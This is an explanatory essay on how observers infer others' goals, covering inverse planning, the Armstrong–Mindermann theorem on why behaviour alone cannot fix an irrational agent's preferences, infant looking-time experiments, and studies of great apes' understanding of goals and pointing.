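# How speech, communicative cues and teaching settle intentions that behavior leaves ambiguous

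## What does behavior leave open about a person's goals?

Goal attribution is the act of judging what an agent is trying to bring about. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Someone who sees a man pat his pockets at his own front door, for example, may conclude that he is looking for his keys. But nobody can see a goal, and the same behavior can fit many goals. The man may only be checking that he still has his wallet. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Psychologists face this problem when they study how children develop the ability to attribute goals and whether other animals share it. Economists face it when they estimate what consumers want from what they buy. So do computer scientists, who have worked since 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants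 from a record of what they did.

Yet people usually agree about what others are trying to do. Watching may be enough, given what people already assume about one another. Or people may agree because they also talk, make eye contact and teach each other, starting in the first months of life. How much of the agreement comes from each source matters to psychology and to anyone who hopes to build a machine that learns what people want by observing them.

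### Planning in reverse

The best-known formal account of goal attribution is inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it with vision. Physics takes a scene and produces an image, and the visual system has to work back from the image to the scene. Likewise a person starts from a goal and produces actions, and the observer has to work back from the actions to the goal. The rule for working back is Bayes' rule:

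P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(goal)

The observer wants to find the term on the left, the probability that the agent has a certain goal given what the agent did. The prior, P(goal), is the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing anything. The likelihood, P(actions | goal, planner), is the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one.

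To judge how likely an action is given a goal, an observer needs some idea of the agent's planner, the process, rational or not, that turns what the agent wants into behavior. Most models assume what psychologists call the principle of rational action, which *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes as people typically choosing actions "likely to achieve their goals or maximize their rewards". The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) is typical. In it, the probability of an action falls exponentially as the cost of the best plan that could follow it rises, and a parameter, β, sets how steeply. An agent with a large β almost always takes the best action, while one with a β near zero chooses almost at random.

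Suppose a figure on a screen walks around a wall that has a gap in it. If the figure were heading for the corner just behind the gap, it would probably have gone through, so that goal becomes less likely and the others more likely. Adults who watch such scenes reason in much the same way. But Baker and colleagues say that inferring goals from behavior is an ill-posed problem, and that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what agents want and how they think. Their formula has no symbol for the planner because they fix it in advance.

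### One policy, many goals

People are not reliably rational. They procrastinate, forget, overrate their chances and give in to temptation. These lapses follow patterns, so an observer who treats them all as random noise will be misled. The observer therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how that person plans from behavior alone.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how much behavior leaves open about a person's goals. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and a planner p. The planner turns R into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner with this reward function would produce exactly this behavior.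 The observer has to infer R from π.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. One such planner ignores its input and outputs π for every reward function, so p(R) = π whatever R is. Behavior alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Several pairs of planner and reward function R are compatible with the same policy π. In one, R gives one point to whatever the person in fact does and nothing to any alternative, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair reproduces the policy exactly, and on this reading the person is perfectly rational and wants precisely to do what she does. A second pair reverses the sign of both parts, so that R penalizes everything she does and the planner always picks the worst action available. The two reversals cancel, leaving her behavior unchanged, and the same is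 true for any pair. For example, a mother who loves her children and looks after them well has the same policy as one who hates them and is always wrong about how to harm them. In a third pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner carries out π, which describes a person who wants nothing and acts from habit.

More observation cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and can predict every action. All the compatible pairs make the same predictions, so no further action could favor one pair over another.

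In this respect the result is worse than the ambiguities researchers had long known about, which arise even when the agent is rational and the observer knows it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behavior, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Another ambiguity comes from shaping, in which an agent gets a bonus on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, with a correction for the delay. This changes the rewards but not the agent's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, in a fixed environment, behavior identifies a reward function only up to such a shaping term, however rich the data. If the agent is optimal, an observer can remove much of this ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments, but there is no such guarantee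 when the planner is unknown.

### Ana's lunch

Suppose Ana eats in a canteen that offers cake or fruit, and she takes cake on 80% of days. One explanation is that she wants cake and chooses with a little noise. In the usual noisy-rational model with β set to 1, cake only has to be worth about 1.39 units more to her than fruit to produce the 80%. Another explanation is that she wants fruit but gives in to an impulse to take cake on 80% of days.

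Suppose a woman takes cake eight times and fruit twice over ten days. If she wants cake and takes it with probability 0.8 each day, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The probability is the same if she wants fruit but gives in to impulse with probability 0.8 each day. Her choices therefore give an observer no reason to favor either explanation. An observer who starts out 50% or 70% confident that she wants cake will be exactly as confident after ten days, or after ten years.

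Observation is still very good at ruling out explanations that predict the wrong behavior. Suppose someone thinks Ana flips a coin. That explanation gives the ten-day sequence a probability of about 0.001, roughly a seventh of what the other two give it. If the pattern holds for a hundred days, the other two give the full sequence a probability more than two hundred million times higher than the coin does. But observation can't distinguish between explanations that predict the right behavior for different reasons.

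An observer could test the impulse theory by moving the cake to the far end of the building. If Ana then takes fruit, the theory looks better. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that makes this kind of inference. It assumes that people may discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that the value of a reward at delay d is multiplied by a factor such as 1/(1 + kd). Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. In the paper's example, a simulated agent chooses among restaurants, and a donut shop is most tempting when it is close by. Over three episodes, the agent ends up at the donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A standard model infers that the agent prefers donuts, while the program gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers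 the cafe.

This is progress, and it shows that varied observations can separate a want from a lapse once the observer has a theory of lapses. But the result depends on that theory, which treats what a person prefers from a distance as what she really wants and what she grabs close up as temptation. Someone else might hold that the close-up choice shows what she really wants, and that she chooses fruit from afar only because she is too lazy to walk. The data also fit that explanation. Evans and colleagues get an answer because they consider only a few kinds of agent, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the possible agents haven't been restricted in this way.

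### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is to argue that Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler explanation, fails to exclude the odd pairs. Scientists often use the rule to set aside strange hypotheses that fit the data, and most readers will feel that the odd pairs should be set aside too, since nobody believes in the mother who tries and fails to harm her children. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, urged them to emphasize the argument about Occam's razor, because Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved a very similar impossibility theorem a year earlier.

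The complexity of a thing here is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy in one easy step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The odd pairs are close to this minimum. "Do π and want nothing", for example, adds only a few symbols to a description of π. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite, so a sensible account of a person and its exact reverse have nearly the same complexity. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true account of a person could be a single character long.

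The last step of the argument, that the true account is more complex than the odd ones, is looser. An account that people would accept has to record which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods. A true account would have to class this as a bias, measure it, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the purchases but does not label any of them as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this extra information makes the true account longer.

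Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a human being's behavior works through actual wants and biases. The odd pairs are all built from the policy, and something has to generate that policy. The true account could then be the simplest despite being complicated, and nothing in the proofs excludes this. The laws of physics are complicated too, and no one gives up on Occam's razor for that reason. But even if the true account were the shortest, an account that reversed both the person's wants and the way they act on them would be only a few symbols longer. Which of the two is shorter may depend on notation, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" need about the same space. This is harmless for someone who only wants to predict behavior, because both accounts predict it equally well, but a machine meant to give people what they want could do the opposite if it used the wrong one.

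Another reviewer for NIPS made the more practical complaint that everyone knows rewards are ambiguous and existing methods perform well enough anyway. Often they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. People are fairly good at choosing roads, so assuming they are nearly rational does little harm. In general, though, Rawat and Rust find that no one can identify rewards without strong assumptions that are hard to verify, and that there is still little work on agents who plan imperfectly.

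Inferring what a person wants from their behavior requires an assumption that links the two, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. No amount of observing the behavior can establish it. Examples are "people are fully rational" and "what people do on impulse is not what they want". Behavioral economists make such an assumption when they treat an odd choice as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen after correct reasoning. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they presuppose a rational agent trapped inside a psychological exterior. Researchers also supply the model of how people choose that *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses to recover values, though the paper reports that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself".

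Such an assumption can be short even if the wants it picks out are complicated. The essay *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a hypothetical short program that scans an artificial agent's code, finds the component that serves as its reward function, and reads it. The program would find no such component in a human brain, but the example shows that the theorem doesn't rule out short assumptions that work. The difficulty is finding ones that are true of people.

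### The argument from human agreement

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for normative assumptions in people themselves. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people judge what others want and when they act irrationally all the time, and their judgments often match. They must therefore share normative assumptions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that people can predict what others would value even when they barely know them, and even for outcomes the others have never considered. For example, someone who does not want the flu will probably value a vaccine.

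Behavior alone doesn't determine a person's goals, yet people still converge on what those goals are. One argument with practical appeal is that behavior must therefore be enough when combined with the assumptions people bring to it. If so, a machine given the same assumptions should reach the same conclusions by watching.

One trouble with this is that observers can converge on the same judgment about an agent's goal without that judgment being accurate. Suppose ten of Ana's colleagues all start out 90% sure that anyone who takes cake that often wants cake. After a year of lunches, they are all still 90% sure. They agree completely because they started with the same assumption, not because of anything they saw, and if Ana wants fruit, all ten favor the wrong answer. Real people also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite work in which Americans and Indians gave systematically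 different explanations of the same behavior.

The other problem is where the agreement comes from. Ana's colleagues eat with her and talk to her as well as watch what she does, and they grew up among people who explained to them why others act as they do. They therefore have at least three kinds of evidence that a silent record of Ana's choices would leave out. Testimony is what a person says, here mostly about her own goals, wants and intentions. An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact or the calling of a name, that shows someone that a communication is meant for them. Pedagogy is deliberate teaching, in which a person chooses actions or words for what a learner will infer from them. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* reviews models of teaching in which teacher and learner reason about each other. The teacher picks what will be most useful to the learner, and the learner interprets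 it knowing that the teacher picked it.

If people owe much of their agreement about goals to speech, cues and teaching, then that agreement is weak evidence of what they could learn from watching alone, whether or not the theorem also covers utterances. The objection also applies to the normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people do not learn these from observations, but that leaves open whether people are born with them or pick them up from the adults who talk to them as children. The argument from agreement would be stronger if infants attribute goals before they understand words, or if apes do so without language. It would be weaker if observers change their minds about a goal when someone adds a glance, a sentence or a lesson to the same action.

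## What goals can infants recognize before they understand words?

Infants cannot report what they think someone is trying to do, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a typical experiment, an infant watches the same short event again and again. The infant looks for less time as the event becomes familiar, a decline called habituation. Once the infant looks only about half as long as at the start, the experimenter shows two altered versions of the event and times how long the infant looks at each. A trial usually ends when the infant looks away for two seconds.

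Researchers generally take a longer look as a sign of surprise. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) call this the violation-of-expectation method, since infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations than at events that confirm them. But infants also look longer at things that are merely visually new. Careful experimenters therefore make the expected event look at least as new as the unexpected one, so that novelty alone can't produce the predicted result.

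### Reaching hands and jumping balls

Many laboratories have adapted a reaching experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, and *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reviews the work that followed. In the experiment, infants watched a hand grasp one of two toys until they habituated. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either to the new place for the same toy or to the old place for the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though it followed the familiar path. Six-month-olds did the same, and 5-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Nine-month-olds did not react this way when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

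The usual conclusion is that infants saw the hand as going for a particular toy. But Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that an infant might link the hand with the toy it ends up on without understanding that the hand moved in order to get it. To test whether someone sees an action as a means to an end, Csibra suggests checking whether they expect it when it isn't needed. Someone who understands that people pull a cork to get at the wine wouldn't expect them to do it to an empty bottle.

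In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small ball approached a barrier, went back, and then jumped over the barrier to reach a larger ball. After the infants habituated, the barrier disappeared, and the small ball either jumped as before or went straight to the larger ball. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them. A control group that had watched the same jump with the barrier behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing, looked about equally at both test events. In a later version without signs that the ball moved by its own power, 9- and 12-month-olds still looked longer at the needless jump, but 6-month-olds did not.

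### Efficiency as an assumption

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) explain these results with a strict version of the principle of rational action. Under this version, a goal explains an action if, and only if, the action is "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the circumstances allow. They call interpreting events this way the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance and knows any two of the action, the goal and the physical constraints on the agent can work out the third. The infants who watched the jumping ball knew the goal and saw the constraint change, so they could predict a new action.

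By 12 months, infants also seem to infer goals they have never seen anyone reach. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball chases a small one, which slips through a narrow gap and out of view. The large ball takes a detour around the gap and follows. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In another test, the small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the large ball went past it. Infants of this age can also infer an obstacle they can't see. If a ball jumps over an area hidden by a screen, they look longer when the screen is removed and there is no obstacle behind it.

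In the formula for inverse planning, the assumption that agents act efficiently serves as the planner, and it sharply narrows the possible goals. Without it, the jumping ball could be trying to get away from the larger ball and choosing the worst route every time. Assuming efficiency rules this out, because a ball that wanted to get away would have moved away. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every observer needs a normative assumption of this kind, and infants seem to rely on this one well before their first birthday. Eye contact, to which young infants are very sensitive, cannot be the source of the assumption during the experiment, because the balls have no eyes.

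Infants may not be judging what the agent wants. Gergely and colleagues originally argued that 12-month-olds attribute intentions to the ball. Csibra and Gergely later argued that infants need no concept of beliefs or desires, since they can judge the ball's route from the barrier and the end point as the infants themselves see them. The two accounts make the same predictions when the agent knows the facts, but differ when the agent acts on a mistaken belief. Csibra and Gergely say that this way of interpreting actions, which they call the teleological stance, breaks down in such cases because the behavior no longer looks justified.

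Assuming that agents act efficiently may also limit which goals infants recognize. *Teleological Stance*, a thesis by Wik (2021), combined results from 15 papers with 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Infants who had first seen efficient actions looked longer at the inefficient test event by 0.43 standard deviations. Across the 17 control conditions, the difference was close to zero. Infants who see a ball jump for no reason apparently form no expectation about what it will do next. These results provide no evidence that infants attribute a goal to an agent that pursues it inefficiently, as an adult might by concluding that the ball is trying to reach its partner in a silly way.

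By 10 months, infants can recognize a person's goal even when a sensible attempt to achieve it fails. In an experiment that Wik describes, 8-, 10- and 12-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball, sometimes without getting it, though even the failed reaches took a sensible route. The two older groups inferred the goal from both failed and successful reaches, while the 8-month-olds inferred it only from successful ones.

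### What helps and what gets in the way

Woodward's result often disappears if the infant first sees the agent approach an object with nothing else present. When a second object then appears, infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months look equally long whichever object the agent approaches. One explanation is that they attribute a goal but can't tell whether the agent would prefer the new object. Another is that they never attribute a goal, because approaching the only object there does not show that the agent chose it.

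Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, separated these explanations by adding a wall. A red block had to go around the wall to reach a single object, so its path was efficient but revealed no preference. When a second object appeared, infants looked for an average of 10.8 seconds if the block went to it and 7.4 seconds if the block went to the original object. Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer at the change of goal, compared with seven of 16 in a group that saw the same curved path without a wall. The efficient detour restored the effect without showing infants what the block preferred, so the difficulty in the one-object version is probably in attributing a goal at all. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded another 19 infants, mostly for fussiness or procedural problems.

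Appearance also affects whether infants recognize a goal. In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward found that 7- and 12-month-olds treated a grasp as directed at its object when the hand was bare, but not when it wore a glove. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, which concerns infants' expectation that one agent acts coherently, lists other things that help: repetition, different routes to the same end, and an action with a noticeable effect.

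Infants younger than about five months usually fail Woodward's task. They also can't yet grasp things themselves, so some psychologists think infants learn what reaching is for by doing it. Three-month-olds who had practiced picking up toys with Velcro mittens expected an experimenter in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy, while infants without practice did not. But infants also attribute goals to boxes and to physically impossible movements, so their own experience of acting can't be the only source of their understanding of goals.

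*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) offers another explanation, that Woodward's display is ambiguous. The hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, so the person's goal could be either the toy or the place. Older infants favor the toy because they expect people to reach for objects, but 3-month-olds may not expect this. In the ambiguous version, 3-month-olds looked equally long at each test event (22.0 seconds). They looked longer when the person switched toys after reaching for the same toy in two places (13.2 seconds against 9.5), and when the person switched places after reaching to one place for two toys (13.2 against 7.3). They did not infer a goal when a hand merely fell onto the objects.

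An observer using Bayes' rule would behave the same way. Suppose that people with a goal act on it 90% of the time, and that someone reaches for a bear six times. If the bear is always on the left, the six reaches are equally likely whether the person wants the bear or wants to touch the left side. If the bear is on the left for three reaches and in the middle for the other three, wanting the bear makes the sequence 729 times as likely as wanting to touch the left side does. Three-month-olds do not understand words, so they infer the goal from what they see.

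### Is it only novelty?

Some psychologists think that infants in these experiments are reacting to how the events look rather than to goals. Infants attend to changes in color, shape, brightness and motion, and any two test events must differ in at least one of these.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this objection on 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Across the studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, by 0.29 standard deviations, or about 2.1 seconds. They also looked longer at the expected event, which was visually new, than at the last repetition of the familiar one, by 0.24 standard deviations, or about 1.7 seconds. If both effects came from one process, the same factors should strengthen or weaken both. But infants who habituated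 faster reacted more only to visual novelty, and older infants reacted less only to unexpected events.

This is good evidence that visual novelty does not explain the whole effect. But the effect is small, and one test for publication bias suggested that studies with weak results were missing. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, but it remained reliably above zero. The analysis also included studies of whether infants expect objects to fall or to stay solid, so it supports the method in general more than any particular claim about goals. The control groups are better evidence about goals, because if infants had only liked or disliked the look of a jump, it should not have mattered where the barrier had stood earlier.

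Infants may look longer at the needless jump because they expect to learn more from it, rather than because it surprises them, though they would still have to notice that it is needless. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study by many laboratories, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood. In *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, a model in which people look for as long as they expect to learn something fits the data better than one based on surprise.

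### Predicting a reach and judging a helper

Infants who understand a goal might use it to predict what comes next. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds do this, looking ahead to the toy a hand had been grasping even after the toy had moved. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions (2019)* reports that two laboratories looked for the same ability. One ran five experiments with 12-month-olds (144 participants), using human and animated agents. The other tested 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults (104 participants). Infants did not look ahead to the goal in any of the experiments. They looked along the path the agent had taken before, even in a direct replication of the 2012 study.

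Predicting where a hand will go is harder than reacting to where it went, because the infant has to find the toy's new place before the hand arrives. Infants could recognize a goal and still fail to use it to predict the reach. But the result weakens the claim that they use goals flexibly, and it suggests that infants in other studies may have predicted correctly because the hand repeated the same path.

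Evidence is also weak for the more ambitious claim that infants prefer those who help others reach their goals. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in the final sample. Only 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. To prefer the helper, an infant has to recognize the climber's goal, see what the other character does about it, and care. A failure at any of these steps would give the same result, so we can infer little from the study about whether infants recognize the climber's goal.

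Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that 11-month-olds looked more at puppets who returned a dropped ball than at puppets who took it away. The preference was clear only when the puppets behaved consistently. When puppets acted one way four times and then the other way once, the evidence for a preference was mixed, and when the odd act came first, infants showed no preference.

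The contrast is clearest in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025). In it, 12-month-olds watched a figure that had to go around a wall to reach a strawberry until a second figure cleared a shorter way. Infants looked for 17.3 seconds when the first figure took a needless detour and 10.0 seconds when it went straight. These data were about 324 times as likely if infants expect efficiency as if they don't. But in another experiment, 24 infants looked equally long whether the helper moved an obstacle that was in the way or one that wasn't. Infants seemed to understand that the first figure was going for the strawberry, but gave no sign of understanding that the second was trying to make this easier.

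### A short list of goals

In all of these experiments, the experimenter decides beforehand on a few possible goals for the agent, such as a bear or a ball, or an object or a place. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, tested a finer distinction by asking whether 12-month-olds think a person reaching for a toy wants that particular toy or any toy of the same kind. Even in that study, the possible goals were visible objects that a person could touch.

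Infants can therefore learn some goals by watching, which lends some support to the idea that people's agreement about goals rests on shared assumptions and observation. But telling a person's values from their errors is a much larger task. The observer has to consider goals beyond the objects in view, and allow for the possibility that people pursue their goals poorly. An infant who applied the efficiency principle to Ana's lunches would conclude that she wants cake, because she walks straight to it and takes it. That conclusion would be wrong if Ana takes the cake on impulse.

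## What do great apes understand of others' goals and gestures?

Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans have no language of their own, but they live in groups where it is useful to know others' goals. If these great apes attribute goals, then goal attribution does not require speech. They are an imperfect test of whether watching alone is enough, because most apes in experiments have spent years around human keepers, though few have had anyone explain to them why people act as they do.

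In the 1990s, the evidence that great apes understand others' goals looked weak. Povinelli and colleagues had one person spill a chimpanzee's juice by accident and another pour it on the floor on purpose, and the chimpanzees showed no preference between the two people. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, recalls that he and Josep Call concluded in 1997 that there was no solid evidence that any nonhuman primate understood others' mental states. The juice experiment is hard to interpret, though, because a chimpanzee could see that one person meant to waste the juice and still not mind who brought the next cup.

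### Unwilling or unable

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, watched how chimpanzees behaved when a person failed to feed them. An experimenter repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a clear panel. On some trials the food did not arrive, either because he was unwilling to give it or because he tried and could not. The chimpanzees, who had not been trained for the task, begged more, made more noise and left the testing station sooner when he was unwilling than when he was unable.

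The experimenter acted unwilling to give food by staring at it without offering it, eating it, or teasing the chimpanzee with it. Each of these acts was matched with two in which he was trying to give the food, but the food and his gaze moved in much the same way. In the two matched with teasing, he dropped the food so that it rolled back to him, or tried in vain to force it through a small hole.

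The variety matters because any single pair of actions will differ in some visible detail, and a chimpanzee might react to that detail alone. Teasing looks more like fumbling than like eating, so a chimpanzee that went by appearances should have reacted to the teaser as it did to the fumbler. According to Tomasello, the chimpanzees instead reacted to the teaser much as they did to the man who ate the food.

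This bears on the problem of distinguishing what people want from how well they act on it. Infants seem to form no expectation about a ball that jumps for no reason, whereas the chimpanzees apparently recognized that a clumsy man was trying. But his failure was easy to recognize because they could see the food fall. If Ana takes cake on impulse when she really wants fruit, her lapse looks just like a deliberate choice because there is no visible sign of failure.

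### Goals or cues?

*'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017) describes a rival view, that animals match what they see to similar past scenes and expect the same outcome. A chimpanzee may know from experience that food tends to arrive when a hand keeps pushing it toward the panel, but not when the person starts chewing. It would then not need to understand what the person wants. Call and colleagues' variations make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because an ape that has lived with people may have learned something about each kind of action.

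Other animals pass similar tests, which makes the apes' results harder to interpret. Canteloup and Meunier tested 15 Tonkean macaques with one unwilling condition and one unable condition. The monkeys spent about 35% of the time trying to grab a raisin when the experimenter teased them with it at an open hole, and 14% when a shutter covered the hole. They only had to notice the shutter to respond differently, and Canteloup and Meunier themselves credit them with reading movements and physical constraints. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) adapted the test for dogs in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. Either many mammals attribute goals or an animal can pass some versions of the test without doing so. But capuchin monkeys distinguish unwilling from unable when a human acts and not when inanimate rods do, which suggests that they respond to more than the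 movement of the food.

A stricter control keeps the person's movements identical and changes only what came before. Tomasello describes two studies in which Buttelmann and colleagues did this. In one, an ape first watched a person handle locks and latches on several boxes. The person either opened them and handed over the food inside, or left them shut and gave the ape food from a pocket. The person then twirled a metal piece on top of another box, which the ape knew contained food. Apes of all four species tended to wait longer if they had seen the earlier boxes opened, presumably because they took the twirling as an attempt to open this one.

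The other study involved only chimpanzees. A person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food some meters away. When the person stood up and turned toward the bucket, the chimpanzee usually rushed there first. But if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie in that direction, or someone had thrown the person a clipboard that landed short, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer.

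In inverse planning, standing up and turning is about as likely whether the person wants the bucket or the clipboard, so the movement favors neither goal. Any difference in how probable the two goals are has to come from the prior, which the fallen clipboard changes before the person moves. If the chimpanzees were attributing goals, they were using the situation as well as the movement.

The cue account might still explain these results. The apes that waited longer at the box had earlier seen a person handle latches and then produce food from a box, so they may simply have expected food again. A sudden noise or a flying clipboard might also make a chimpanzee hesitate for reasons unrelated to anyone's goal.

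Buttelmann's group also tested whether apes understand why someone chooses a particular means. Human-raised chimpanzees watched a person turn on a light with a foot. They sometimes copied this odd method, but not when the person's hands had been full, as if they understood that the person had used a foot only because no hand was free. This resembles the efficiency principle that infants apply to jumping balls. But when apes of all four species watched a person pick a tool, only the orangutans took into account whether the person had been free to choose.

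Kano and Call found that apes looked in advance at the object a person usually reached for, even after it had moved, but made no such predictions about a mechanical claw. Two laboratories failed to find a similar ability in infants, so it would be wise to repeat the ape experiment before concluding that apes are better at this than one-year-olds.

Scientists who study apes also face ambiguous behavior, since what an ape does may fit both the account that it attributes goals to others and the account that it responds to learned cues. But the two accounts can predict different behavior in situations that are new to the ape, so further experiments can favor one of them. So far the cue account has needed a different learned association for almost every experiment, while an ability to attribute goals would explain most of the results. Tomasello reports that animal cognition researchers now generally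 agree that apes understand others as having goals, and that this agreement rests on the variety of methods rather than on any single study.

### Tomasello's account

Tomasello holds that apes understand others as agents who pursue goals and who see, hear and know things. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one will go for food that a barrier hides from the dominant, even when the low-ranking chimpanzee has to choose before the dominant enters the room. It is less clear whether apes understand that others can hold false beliefs. Some studies of where apes look suggest they do, but Tomasello gives more weight to tests in which apes have to act on another's false belief, which he says they have consistently failed.

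Tomasello's explanation of how these skills evolved starts with apes' knowledge of themselves. Apes that haven't seen which of two tubes contains food often bend down to look before choosing. If they have heard the food rattle in one tube, they don't look. They seem to know when they lack information. Tomasello proposes that apes came to attribute to others the states they monitor in themselves, because competition for fruit made it useful to predict what rivals would do.

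The best evidence for the link is an experiment by Karg and colleagues. Chimpanzees learned that they could see through a screen lid on a box from one angle. Later they stood where the lid looked opaque, while a human competitor looked at it from the angle they had used before. The chimpanzees tended to leave the food in that box and go for food under a lid that the competitor could not see through. They could have known what the competitor saw only from their own earlier view. This shows that apes can use their own experience to understand someone else's, but it is little evidence of how the ability evolved, and Tomasello acknowledges that the ecological conditions are unknown. He predicts that species with more self-control will also be better at predicting others, which researchers could test.

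Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding of intentions, shared intentions*, argue that children combine the general ape understanding of goals with a uniquely human drive to share emotions, experience and activities. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes extensive observations of three young human-raised chimpanzees, who never held up an object to show it to someone or pointed at something just to share their interest. Human infants do both from about age one.

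### Following a point

Understanding a helpful gesture takes more than attributing a goal to an action. *Inferential Communication*, a review of primate communication, treats working out what someone wants to do as a prerequisite for interpreting what they communicate. When a person reaches for a cup, an observer need only understand that she wants it, but when she points at it to help him, he has to understand that she wants him to learn something. Under a definition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, she must also want him to recognize that intention.

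Psychologists use the object-choice task to test whether apes understand pointing. An experimenter hides food in one of two or three opaque containers and then points to the right one. Human infants do well from about 12 months. Apes have usually chosen at random, even though they readily follow a person's gaze. For decades many researchers took this to mean that apes don't understand that someone might want to inform them. An ape may follow the point to the container, see nothing interesting there, and have no reason to think that the gesture concerned food.

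In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) tested pointing in a task where the animal didn't have to guess at hidden food or expect help. They put two visible objects within the animal's reach, and a person pointed to the one she wanted and gave food in return for it. None of the 20 chimpanzees chose the right object more often than chance would explain, although they handed over whatever they had picked in 96% of trials. Nine of 32 dogs beat chance. An inability to imagine that people are helpful can't fully explain why chimpanzees fail to follow pointing, because they also failed when the point was a demand.

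Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, reviewed experiments on 2,534 dogs and nonhuman primates and found that researchers had tested the two groups differently. These differences may have contributed to the results that persuaded many people that domestication gave dogs a social skill apes lack. Apes usually sit behind a barrier, while dogs seldom do. In one study, a fence lowered dogs' success by 31%, and dogs in a study by Kirchhofer also did worse behind a barrier. Experimenters often place containers about 40 centimeters apart for primates and about two meters apart for dogs, so an ape may be looking at the containers and miss the gesture. Pet dogs also spend their lives with people, and shelter and kennel-bred dogs do poorly.

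Clark and colleagues say that the difference between dogs and apes disappears when the animals have comparable histories and take comparable tests. Their critique removes the main reason for ranking dogs above apes, but it does not show what an ape understands when it follows a point.

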